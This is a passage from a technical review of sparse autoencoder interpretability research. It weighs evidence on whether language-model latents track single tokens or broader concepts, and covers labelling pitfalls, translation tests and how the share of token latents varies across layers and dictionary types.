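These single-token latents are probably also an easy case. Most of them are in layer 0, where a latent for "Manhattan" should fire in crime reports, restaurant reviews and history books, so its examples share the word and little else. The "Development" latent is harder because its examples also share a subject. Conceptual labels are therefore probably more common for token-in-context latents than for single-token latents, but the figures from Cho and colleagues don't test this.

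### An earlier case in BERT

Researchers had already found that top-activating examples can suggest a concept that does not hold in other text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and, for each neuron they sampled, read the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most strongly.

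Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of three corpora. The Quora questions that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset began with dates and were about historical events. Those from novels were about people handling objects, such as a character taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Someone who read only the Quora list could reasonably have called it a neuron for song titles.

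The paper compares 25 neurons with 33 random directions in the same space and 29 random sets of sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. A clear pattern among the top sentences was therefore not evidence that a neuron was special. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this:

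- Each corpus covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which corpus a sentence came from, so the strongest sentences in different corpora come from different regions of the space.
- BERT places similar sentences near each other. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents.
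- People differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of cases, while another found more patterns than there were cases.

Unusual sentences also made up much of the lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions made up 48% of the entries. However, the effect persisted after the researchers removed those questions.

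Some associations held in every corpus, but most did not. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. These pairs most often involved quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was". The researchers used words as a stand-in for concepts, so they could not have found a concept with no vocabulary of its own.

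These results may overstate the problem for SAEs. Bolukbasi and colleagues used one dense vector for each sentence, while an SAE latent is inactive at most positions and its examples show which token activated it. This makes a false pattern easier to notice, but the underlying cause remains because the top examples still come from one corpus with its own regularities.

### Which changes to labelling help?

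The best-supported change is to show the explainer weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. In tests on a Gemma-2-9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activations than from only the top. Showing more examples also helped a little, raising the fuzzing score from 0.73 with ten examples to 0.76 with 40, but using 60 brought no further improvement. A false label can also score higher, so these gains don't directly show that the labels became better at separating words from concepts. Including weaker examples could plausibly help with that, because they should come from a wider range of text, which makes it harder for one topic to cover them all.

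Better negative examples would address the scoring problem more directly. If all the inactive texts in the "wait" example contained reasoning, the label "step-by-step reasoning" would be wrong about all of them. Its average would drop from 76% to 47%, while "the word 'wait'" would still score 100%.

Negative examples that contain the latent's own token can show that a lexical label is too broad. If a latent fires on "the" only in mathematics, for example, a passage where "the" appears and the latent stays off would show that "the word 'the'" is too broad a label. A pure "wait" latent fires on every "wait", so it has no such passages, and a search that finds none would support the plain lexical label.

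The argument for these negatives is stronger than the direct evidence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels on a similar kind of negative, passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. These passages will often be close in subject or wording, but they may not contain the same token. The same tests draw examples from every quartile of activation, score the labels on articles that the explainer did not see, and have two language models each test the other's labels. Ma and colleagues' counterexample search offers indirect support, because Gemini mostly ended up describing turns of phrase after it had seen text with the right words but no reasoning. But they did not label the same latents without counterexamples, so it's unclear how much the counterexamples changed the descriptions.

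Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly recommend using several corpora, and the "wait" example shows why this could help. When half of the texts in a corpus contain reasoning, 94% of the texts that activate the latent are reasoning texts. In a general corpus where only one text in 100 contains reasoning, the share is 13%. Examples from both corpora would give an explainer good reason to label the latent as the word "wait" rather than as "reasoning".

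*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares labels across four corpora and concludes that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in label scores. A difference in score between two dictionaries may therefore reflect how the researchers labelled them. Many latents also fire too rarely to have ten examples in every corpus. They would often drop out of a comparison across corpora, and their labels would still depend on a handful of sentences from one source.

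## Which latents follow a meaning across different words?

None of the "reasoning" latents in the counterexample search qualified as concept latents, but other concepts have better candidates. Several come from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

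### A bridge, a bug and an addition

The best-known of these latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, after removing any English in parentheses. This tests the first condition, that the latent fires across different wordings. In every example they show, it had the highest average activation of any latent. The Greek name only spells out the sound of "Golden Gate", but the Russian and Vietnamese names are translations, so they don't look or sound like the English.

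The latent also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the dictionary was trained only on text. Matching a list of the bridge's names in many languages could explain the earlier results, but not this one.

The evidence is weaker for the second condition, that the latent does not fire when the words appear without the meaning. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 cases in which the latent fired, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). The strong activations all fitted the label well, while some weak ones occurred on other San Francisco landmarks. These ratings could reveal a latent that fires on the right words in the wrong sense only if ordinary text contains such cases. "Golden Gate Bridge" nearly always means the bridge, so a latent for the phrase would score just as well. A better test would use the words in a different sense, such as a notice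 about a card game at the Golden Gate bridge club.

There is evidence that a latent for errors in code meets both conditions. Templeton and colleagues first saw it fire on a Python function with the variable "right" mistyped as "rihgt". It fired on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not on "turn rihgt" in walking directions, which supports the second condition. It also fires on division by zero, on a call to repeat a message −1 times, and on false assertions such as `1==2`. These errors share no wording with the typo, which supports the first condition and is evidence that the latent is not just a token-in-context latent for misspellings in code.

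Besides having no bug, the walking directions differ from the code in many other ways. A program that used the name "rihgt" consistently would run correctly, so testing the latent on it would show whether the latent responds to the error or to the odd spelling.

A third latent, for functions that add numbers, passed this stricter kind of test. Two short programs each define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies. The function `bar` calls `foo` in one program and `goo` in the other. Both programs end with `bar(1, 2)`, but the latent fires only when `bar` calls `foo`. Neither the token "bar" nor the presence of an addition can explain the difference, because both programs contain them. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the second condition. The examples are all code, however, so "addition in code" is a safer label than "addition".

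Templeton and colleagues also steered the model with other latents. When they set the error latent to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. Setting the addition latent to five times its maximum made the model treat a multiplication as an addition. As with the reasoning latents, steering shows that these latents influence the model, but it tests neither condition.

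The bridge latent was one of four chosen because they were easy to interpret, and the paper does not present them as typical. It also says that sensitivity, or how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, was hard to measure.

### Similar text may repeat the same word

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a latent's sensitivity by showing a language model 15 short passages that activate the latent, asking for ten more like them, and counting how many of the new passages activate it. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, they found 1,347 latents with high label scores. Only 82 of these (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages. These failures seem to come from the latents rather than the passages, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the originals, compared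 with 83% of genuine activating passages.

A high score on this test doesn't show that a latent is conceptual, because the new passages can repeat the same words, and the first condition requires different ones. The paper illustrates the method with a latent for watermelons. The new passages, about a sorbet recipe and a craving during pregnancy, contain the word "watermelon", so a single-token latent for that word would get a perfect score.

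The test also left out about four-fifths of the 10,000 latents in the original sample. Some fired too rarely, and others did not fire on their own examples once these were cut to about 20 tokens. The cut would often exclude latents that need a long context, which may include some of the most conceptual ones.

A latent can also miss a paraphrase because the activation rule in a TopK dictionary keeps only the highest-ranked latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives an example in which "her brother's favorite color" becomes "her brother's most cherished color". One latent ranked 128th on the original, apparently the last place the rule keeps, and 205th on the paraphrase, so it switched off even though its response may have changed only slightly. A single miss is therefore weak evidence against a concept latent, especially one that was barely active on the original.

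### Evidence from translation

Translation is a stronger test than paraphrase because it changes nearly every token. It also exposes latents that merely detect a language. Like the Arabic-script latent, a latent for Italian text could fire on thousands of different words, but it would not fire on a Korean translation of the same text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for such latents in 15 languages.

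In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for those languages. For each concept in each language, they trained a classifier on the model's activations and listed the 32 latents that influenced it most.

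The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. This overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents across the lists, so two lists of 32 with a 50% overlap share about 21. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap between different concepts averaged only 13.9%, so most of these latents were not useful to every classifier. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed all latents shared by at least two languages, the accuracy of the Llama classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered accuracy to 64%.

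A plural latent that works across these languages can't depend on an English ending such as "-s", but it may still follow grammar rather than meaning. "Scissors" is grammatically plural even when there is only one pair, so testing the latent on a sentence about one pair would help show which it follows.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether latents follow the meaning of whole sentences. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers checked. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while the words stay the same. Karne recorded which latents were active on the last token of each sentence in Gemma-3-27B, then calculated the Jaccard index for pairs of sentences and averaged it over all layers.

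| The two sentences | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and meaning | 0.13 |

In one middle layer, about 22 latents were active per sentence. With sets of that size, an overlap of 0.39 means about 13 shared latents and an overlap of 0.13 means about five. Having the same content therefore adds roughly eight shared latents.

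That is good evidence that some latents respond to content across languages, but the content could be broad. Unrelated sentences usually differ in topic as well as meaning, so a latent for travel writing would raise the overlap without tracking a sentence's specific meaning. The paraphrases also kept names and numbers, so latents for those could raise it too. The last token is presumably a full stop in most cases, so the comparison mainly tests latents that summarise earlier text and provides little evidence about those that fire on individual words.

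The size of an overlap is also hard to interpret. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that changes in the set of active latents did not match human judgements of how much the concept had changed.

Karne then tested individual latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

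| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Karne emphasises the failures because labels don't reveal them. For example, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The successes matter just as much here, since even in the worst case these latents fired on about 65% of sentences in a language that wasn't used to select them.

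Serbian is related to Russian, so shared pieces of words might explain some of this. But the latents missed Serbian more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, even though Cyrillic Serbian looks more like Russian. Karne attributes the extra misses to Cyrillic Serbian being rarer in the training text. The English and Russian rates are probably slightly too high, since the latents had already fired on close equivalents of those sentences.

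Two other projects report latents shared across languages for particular concepts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) selected toxicity latents separately in each language and found partial overlap, which was mainly in the middle layers and varied by language pair. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) found latents for informal language that recur across languages and have unusually similar decoder directions. Toxic and informal writing both use distinctive vocabulary in every language, so latents for insults or slang could account for much of this sharing. Politely worded threats would be a good way to test this explanation for the toxicity latents.

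All of this work tests only the first condition. None of Karne's comparisons, for example, uses the same words with a different meaning. The "Olympic athletes" latent might also fire on a sentence about a restaurant called The Olympic Athlete.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the passage

Some latents respond to content but don't represent a fixed concept. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies the latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each latent covers one end of the same line. In the middle layers, some of these pairs stay active over long stretches of text and switch from one latent to the other when the subject changes.

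The two latents stand for different things in different passages. In one passage, latent 7541 in layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, and its partner, latent 2009, fires on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. When they asked a language model to explain 7541 from five examples in one passage, it gave specific answers, such as the band Greta Van Fleet. With examples from different passages, it gave vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

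They then tested whether the latents affect what the model writes:

1. They gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in it that activated each latent of a pair for five tokens or more.
2. The model continued the passage three times: once normally, and once with its activations pushed towards each latent.
3. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

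When the push changed the verdict, the change went in the intended direction 76.5% of the time for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% of the time for another in layer 13. For the eleven best pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases. That rose to between 53% and 80% when the judge was given phrases that had activated the same latents in other passages.

Part of this rise is expected, because a continuation resembles the passage it continues. Running the same test on ordinary concept latents would show how much of the rise is specific to these pairs. Sun and colleagues also accept that the latents might represent something general that is hard to put into words. In their examples, one latent of a pair often covers the topic of a text (healthcare, children's mental health) and the other its setting (a press conference, a podcast), so the pairs might represent a contrast between topic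 and setting.

If the context-binding account is right, no list of words predicts when latent 7541 fires, so a lexical label doesn't fit. "Healthcare" doesn't fit either, because it is correct for only one passage. The two latents work more like "the former" and "the latter", which keep two subjects apart without naming either. Even so, both latents would probably have high token entropy.

### Latents as a search vocabulary

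In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used latents in place of words in a search engine. They trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on three retrieval models, which turn texts into vectors so that a search can match questions with documents. They applied BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. They treated each latent as a word and used the square root of its total activation in a document in place of the word count.

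The results suggest that the latents fall somewhere between words and meanings. On BEIR, a set of 15 search benchmarks, BM25 averaged 0.419 with ordinary words, 0.474 with latents from a model called Contriever and 0.526 with latents from a stronger model, Nomic. The latents probably match some relevant documents that use different words from the query. But they also lose some distinctions between words. On the LIMIT benchmark, BM25 found 95% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results with ordinary words and 51% with Contriever's latents. Contriever's usual method loses far more of these distinctions and found under 3%.

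Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the latents into three groups. About a third were lexical, such as one for the word "bridge". Only about 10% followed a narrow meaning, such as one that fires on "buy", "bought" and "purchase". Most of the rest followed a broad topic, such as one for software development that fires on "junior developer" and "source code". The researchers reviewed 500 of Gemini's decisions and agreed with all of them, but it is easier to agree with an answer you are shown than to reach the same answer independently.

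The published examples show only text on which the latents fired. All three examples for the "bridge" latent are names, such as "Mount Hope Bridge", so it may be a token-in-context latent that stays off for "bridge the gap". The "buy" latent meets the first condition, at least for close synonyms. To meet the second, it would have to stay off on "I don't buy that argument".

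## How common is each type, and how does the mix change across layers?

Clavié and colleagues sorted the latents of retrieval models into types, and other researchers have produced counts for ordinary language models. Estimates of the share of latents tied to single tokens range from about 0.1% to 45%. Both extremes come from the same family of dictionaries, and they differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

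| Share | Source | Model and layer | Dictionary | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45% | Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | res-jb | latents that rebuild common single tokens |
| almost 70% | Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | res-jb | latents that rebuild common pairs of tokens |
| 0.12% (364 latents) | Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, all 12 layers | res-jb | latents with one complete word dominating their strongest activations |
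| 24% | Liu and Deng | Gemma-2-2B, average over layers | one SAE per layer | latents that promote a tight group of tokens |
| 17.2% | *Beyond Token Scale* | Qwen3.5-9B-Base, layer 21 | BatchTopK, 65,536 latents | latents with a concept that explains at least six of ten strong activations |

The first two rows overlap, so they can't be added to get a total. A latent for "York" after "New" helps reconstruct a common pair, but it could also count towards the single tokens if "York" alone activates it.

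### Two counts of the same dictionaries

Cho and colleagues found 364 single-token latents among the 294,912 in all 12 layers, a share of 0.12%. They report 1.48% because they divide by 24,576, the width of one layer's dictionary. With a looser setting, the count rises to 7,171, which is 2.4% of all the latents searched but 29.2% of one layer's width. Dividing by one layer's width gives a higher percentage for models with more layers, even when the mix of latents is the same.

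The thresholds matter even more than the denominator. The 4,227 latents found without the complete-word rule are 1.4% of the total. An even looser setting in an appendix, with a minimum gap of 0.15 and a minimum purity of 0.4, gives 12,847 latents (4.4%), which is 87 times the 148 found with the strictest setting.

Even the loosest of these figures is far below 35%. The clearest comparison is in layer 8, where both teams examined the same res-jb dictionary. Cho and colleagues found one single-token latent there. Dooms and Wilhelm ran a unigram test on that layer and found that for about 30% of latents (roughly 7,300), the token that activated the latent in ordinary text was also the token that activated it most strongly in isolation.

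The unigram test counts latents that a token can activate without context, while Cho and colleagues count latents whose lists consist almost entirely of one word. A latent that fires equally on "weeks", "months" and "years" can pass the unigram test, because "months" activates it both in text and alone. It fails Cho and colleagues' test because no single word makes up more than about a third of its list.

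Layer 0 shows roughly how much the stricter count leaves out. The vectors there contain no context yet, so all 24,576 latents must depend on tokens, positions or both. However, only 331 (1.35%) count as single-token latents. The others presumably fire on several words, word fragments, or one word without meeting every threshold.

About two-thirds of the 331 (66.5%) belong to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th by frequency, compared with 26.7% of the other latents in the layer. Only 5.7% belong to the 1,000 most common tokens. Cho and colleagues suggest that very common words don't need a dedicated latent because the model can represent them through context, but that can't be the reason in layer 0, which has no context. The complete-word rule is a likelier cause, at least in part. It excludes commas, full stops and common word endings, which have no space before them, as well as the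 fragments that make up many of the rarer tokens.

### A blinded census of concept latents

The last figure in the table comes from the other end of the range. For the census in *Beyond Token Scale*, the researchers drew 1,000 latents at random from the whole dictionary. For each one, they gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten passages that strongly activate the latent, all from different documents outside the training data. The judge did not know which kind of dictionary the latent came from or how strong the activations were. It assigned one of three levels:

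- Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers at least six of the passages.
- Level 1 means that a single rule about surface form explains at least eight.
- Level 2 means that a single coherent meaning or function accounts for six or more passages better than any other explanation.

A latent passes if it reaches level 2 and no surface-form rule would be enough to explain its pattern. A rule counts as surface form if it depends on particular tokens or set phrases, names, stock text or formatting, punctuation, local syntax, or the spelling of programming terms. In the BatchTopK dictionary, 172 of the 1,000 sampled latents passed (17.2%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 20%). The share was almost the same in Temporal, the other token-level dictionary (16.8%), and higher in the passage-level Mean-Chunk dictionary (34.8%).

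The other 82.8% of the BatchTopK latents are not all lexical. Some have no clear pattern, and the headline figure doesn't separate these from latents that follow a surface rule. Some good candidates for concept latents would probably fail too. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on mentions of the bridge in other languages and on pictures of it, but in ten English passages it would look like a latent for a named entity, which counts as surface form under the instructions. The judge is also told not to accept general similarity of topic. Clavié and colleagues put broad topics in a separate group, which held most of their latents, so this instruction could account for much of the difference between the two studies.

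In other ways, the census is more lenient than the two conditions for a concept latent. It includes no paraphrases or passages where the same words appear without the meaning. A latent for "therefore" in legal arguments might pass as "drawing a legal conclusion" even if it stays off when a judge writes "it follows that". The threshold of six passages out of ten is also fairly low. If a concept explains only half of a latent's strong activations, six or more of ten random ones will still fit it 38% of the time. The 17.2% is best understood as the share of latents that look conceptual from their strongest activations. We don't know how many of them would meet both conditions.

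### Dictionary width

In wider dictionaries, a larger share of latents are single-token latents. Cho and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small dictionaries with widths of 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the model's 768 dimensions. The share rose from 0.8% in the narrowest to 1.48% in the widest, roughly in proportion to $W^{0.3}$, where $W$ is the width.

They describe this increase as sublinear, which is true of the share of single-token latents but not of their number. If each percentage is out of the latents in one layer, the number rises from about 25 (0.8% of 3,072) to about 364 (1.48% of 24,576), which is about 15 times as many for an eightfold increase in width.

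Dooms and Wilhelm found a similar trend when they ran the unigram test on layer 8 dictionaries of different sizes. In larger dictionaries, fewer isolated tokens strongly activated each latent. Small dictionaries had few latents tied to one or a few tokens, medium-sized ones had latents for groups of tokens, and the largest had latents for specific tokens. This makes sense because a dictionary of 3,072 latents has to group GPT-2's roughly 50,000 vocabulary items.

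Bricken and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their larger dictionaries replaced a latent for " P" with many latents for " P" in different contexts. But each of those narrower latents still fires on one token, and the unigram test would count it if that token were enough to activate it. Latents get narrower as dictionaries get wider, and a count based on tokens can't show how much of this is because they fire on fewer different tokens and how much is because they fire in fewer contexts.

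### Dictionary family

The largest reported difference between families is 46-fold, between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues found it by applying their activation-based detector to two models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treat it as a motivating observation because the models also differ in tokenizer, training data and dictionary width.

The difference between the Gemma and Llama figures probably depends on a single Llama latent. The Gemma figure is 0.14% of one layer's width, or about 23 latents in the whole model. One latent in Llama-3.1-8B would be 0.003% of its layer width, which would make the ratio between the two figures exactly 46. Llama Scope's layers are twice as wide, which doubles the ratio. With all latents in each model as the denominator, the ratio would be about 35, and one more Llama latent would halve it. Cho and colleagues also state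 that gap ratios go up to 0.76 in Gemma Scope and 0.17 in Llama Scope. If 0.17 is the maximum, no Llama latent reaches the threshold of 0.3 and the ratio between the models is undefined.

Cho and colleagues blame the near-absence of Llama latents from the count on Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU, which could lower some gap ratios. Suppose a latent has a value of 10 on "import" and 8 on "export", but many other latents have higher values on "export". TopK sets the 8 to zero. JumpReLU, with a threshold of 5, keeps it, and the latent's gap ratio falls to 0.2, below the minimum. The conversion could remove some latents from the count this way, but a latent at 80% of its maximum would usually be among the $k$ largest anyway, so the conversion seems unlikely to remove nearly all of them. Running the detector on the dictionaries from before the conversion would test the explanation.

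The second detector avoids the problem because it uses only decoder directions. Its results as shares of all latents are as follows.

| Model | Dictionary | Latents selected | Share of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 2,626 | 0.62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 4,574 | 0.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 3,759 | 0.55% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 3,206 | 0.75% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 2,265 | 0.28% |
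| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 2,872 | 0.27% |

The 46-fold gap shrinks to a factor of two. These shares show how many of the best-aligned latents in each layer are close to a token embedding in absolute terms, but they don't measure prevalence because the method limits them to about 1%. Llama Scope is not exceptional on this measure, since the BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-3-1B score about the same. Gemma Scope scores nearly three times as high as those dictionaries on the same model, so the choice of dictionary can matter as much as the choice of model.

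The same limit affects a comparison of eight types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In six of them, 0.92% to 0.99% of latents were single-token latents, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference. But 1% of each dictionary is 164 latents, and these six had between 150 and 162, so they had almost no room to differ. A dictionary four times as wide had 654, again almost exactly 1%. Only the two low results, 0.38% for a Gated SAE and 0.42% for a P-Anneal SAE, are informative, and they suggest that the type of SAE can matter.

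The reported trend with model size is doubtful for a related reason. Cho and colleagues report that the share falls from 0.47% (about 77 latents) in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14% (about 23) in Gemma-2-9B. But they also report 0.50%, or 82 latents, for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B alone. That is more than the supposed total for the whole model, and it matches the second detector's count for that layer. The comparison therefore seems to mix results from the two detectors. The second detector alone shows only a small fall, from 0.62% to 0.55%.

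Dooms and Wilhelm ran a small test that uses neither detector. They scored 20 latents from each of several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. The scale ran from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning. The res-jb latents averaged 2.5, and latents from a TopK dictionary that they trained themselves averaged 1.7. Latents from their own ReLU dictionary averaged 1.1, so nearly all of them were single-token latents. They warn that the sample is small, but a difference this large within one layer suggests that training choices strongly affect the mix.

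### From layer 0 to the middle layers

In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 single-token latents (91%) are in layer 0. Another 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues attribute this to context arriving after layer 0.

Their own data suggest that token latents become harder to detect after layer 0 but don't disappear. Their detector counted only two single-token latents in each of layers 5 and 6. But when they looked for latents that keep almost the same direction from one layer to the next, they found mostly single-token latents for names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", with labels that mention the same name in both layers. The unigram results for layer 8 also suggest that token latents persist. A latent for "Scott" in layer 6 could miss a threshold if it responds more strongly to some occurrences of the name than to others, or if it fires weakly on related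 names.

Single-token latents appear to be spread much more evenly across layers in the Gemma models than in GPT-2. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, layer 0 has 82 of them, layers 1 and 2 have just over 150 each, and the number then declines slowly to 99 in layer 9. No layer has more than 6% of the total. But these counts come from the second detector, which takes candidates from the top 1% of every layer and so tends to spread them evenly. Cho and colleagues used that detector on only one layer of GPT-2 Small, layer 0, where it selected 220 latents. Without its results for the other layers, we can't tell how much of the difference between GPT-2 and Gemma comes from the detector.

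The evidence for a break between layers 0 and 1 is better, because it comes from comparing whole dictionaries. Cho and colleagues compared each latent with its closest match in the next layer and counted it as lost if the cosine between the two directions was below 0.3. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of latents were lost between layers 0 and 1, compared with 16.0% between layers 1 and 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and fewer than 5% were lost at later steps.

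They also compared the 50 main directions of each dictionary with those of the next. The alignment is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. In GPT-2 Small the break is sharp, with an alignment of 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and at least 0.9 on average afterwards. In Gemma-2-2B the break is gradual. The alignment starts at 0.23, stays between 0.34 and 0.42 for the next four steps, and averages only 0.51 after that.

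Single-token latents carry over to layer 1 better than other latents do. Their similarity to the closest latent in layer 1 is 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for the rest. This is further evidence that the drop from 331 latents to 17 overstates how much token information the dictionaries lose.

Dooms and Wilhelm report that single tokens are the most common triggers for latents in early layers, and pairs of tokens are the most common in later ones. They suggest this is because attention has combined information from neighbouring positions by the later layers, and because many common words take up more than one token, so the model needs a pair to represent the word.

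A latent for a fixed pair of tokens is still lexical, so a shift from single tokens to pairs is not necessarily a shift towards concepts. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens of a text are generally enough to approximate the model's vector at the final position, even in late layers. Dooms and Wilhelm also ran the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens through the model and found that most layer 8 latents responded to at least one. They described the minority that responded to none as showing more interesting semantic behaviour, so those latents are a good place to look for concept latents. The latents that did respond can't all be lexical, however, because a concept latent should also respond to a short phrase that expresses its concept.

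### Do late layers return to tokens?

Heap and colleagues found that token entropy rises with depth in trained Pythia models, so latents in later layers spread their strongest activations over more tokens. In Pythia models with random weights, entropy stays low and latents do not become more complex with depth. These models have the same number of layers, and their attention still mixes information between positions, so the rise must depend on something the trained models learn.

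Ma and colleagues measured every layer of Gemma-3-4B on solutions to mathematics problems and found a different pattern. Token concentration was lowest and entropy highest in the middle layers. In late layers both measures moved back towards their early values. Ma and colleagues report similar trends in other models. In both studies, latents become less tied to single tokens between the early and middle layers, but the results differ after that.

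Part of the disagreement may come from how often latents fire. If the Gemma curves use the same sample as the rest of the study, they cover 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens, or at most 64,000 positions. A latent that fires on one position in 2,000 would then fire at most 32 times. Even if it fired equally strongly on 32 different tokens, 94% of its activation would fall on its top 30. If latents in late layers fire less often, their concentration will rise whatever they represent. Heap and colleagues used only each latent's top-activating examples, which makes frequent and rare latents easier to compare. They trained dictionaries on only every fourth layer of the largest Pythia model, so they could have missed a fall in its last few layers, but they covered every layer of the smallest models.

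The two studies may also be measuring different effects of a change in what late latents do. Late layers prepare the model's prediction, so a latent there may be related to the next token rather than the one it fires on. Liu and Deng measured both relationships from the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents that match a tight group of input tokens are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Latents that promote a tight group of output tokens are almost absent at first but make up more than half of the latents in the last layer.

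In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both measures are high in early layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. Unlike Llama-3.1-8B, the Gemma models use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so it is hard to tell from the weights alone whether a latent recognises a token or predicts it. The height of these curves depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds, but the shape is stable. When they moved the thresholds between the 25th and 75th percentiles, each output curve kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original.

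Cho and colleagues' second detector, which compares latents with the input embeddings, gives similar results for two of these models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 60% of the latents it selects are in the first six of 32 layers, and only one is in the last layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the number it selects falls from 157 in layer 4 to 42 in layers 25 and 26, then rises to 141 in the last layer. In Gemma-3-1B, however, it selects the fewest latents in layers 1 and 2, and the number per layer is fairly steady from layer 5 onwards.

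A latent that predicts one token can have low or high entropy. A latent that promotes "York" and fires only on "New" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that promotes "the" and fires equally on 16 words that often come before it, such as "of", "in" and "on", has an entropy of 4 bits. An increase in such latents could therefore move the average either way, depending on the text. Mathematics solutions contain many stock sequences, so a predicted token will often follow the same few words, which would raise concentration as in the Gemma results. The general text that Heap and colleagues used is more varied, which would raise entropy as in the Pythia results.

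If this explanation is right, the two studies don't conflict. High entropy in a late layer would also be poor evidence of a concept, because a high-entropy latent may track only a single next word, as the latent that promotes "the" does. No one has tested this explanation. A test would need to apply both measures to the same late-layer dictionary, once on mathematics solutions and once on general text, using the same number of activations for every latent.

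## Do token latents come from the model or from the way dictionaries are trained?

Dooms and Wilhelm scored latents from one layer of GPT-2 Small, and their results suggest that the way a dictionary is trained affects how many token latents it contains. Researchers have proposed three ways training could favour token latents.

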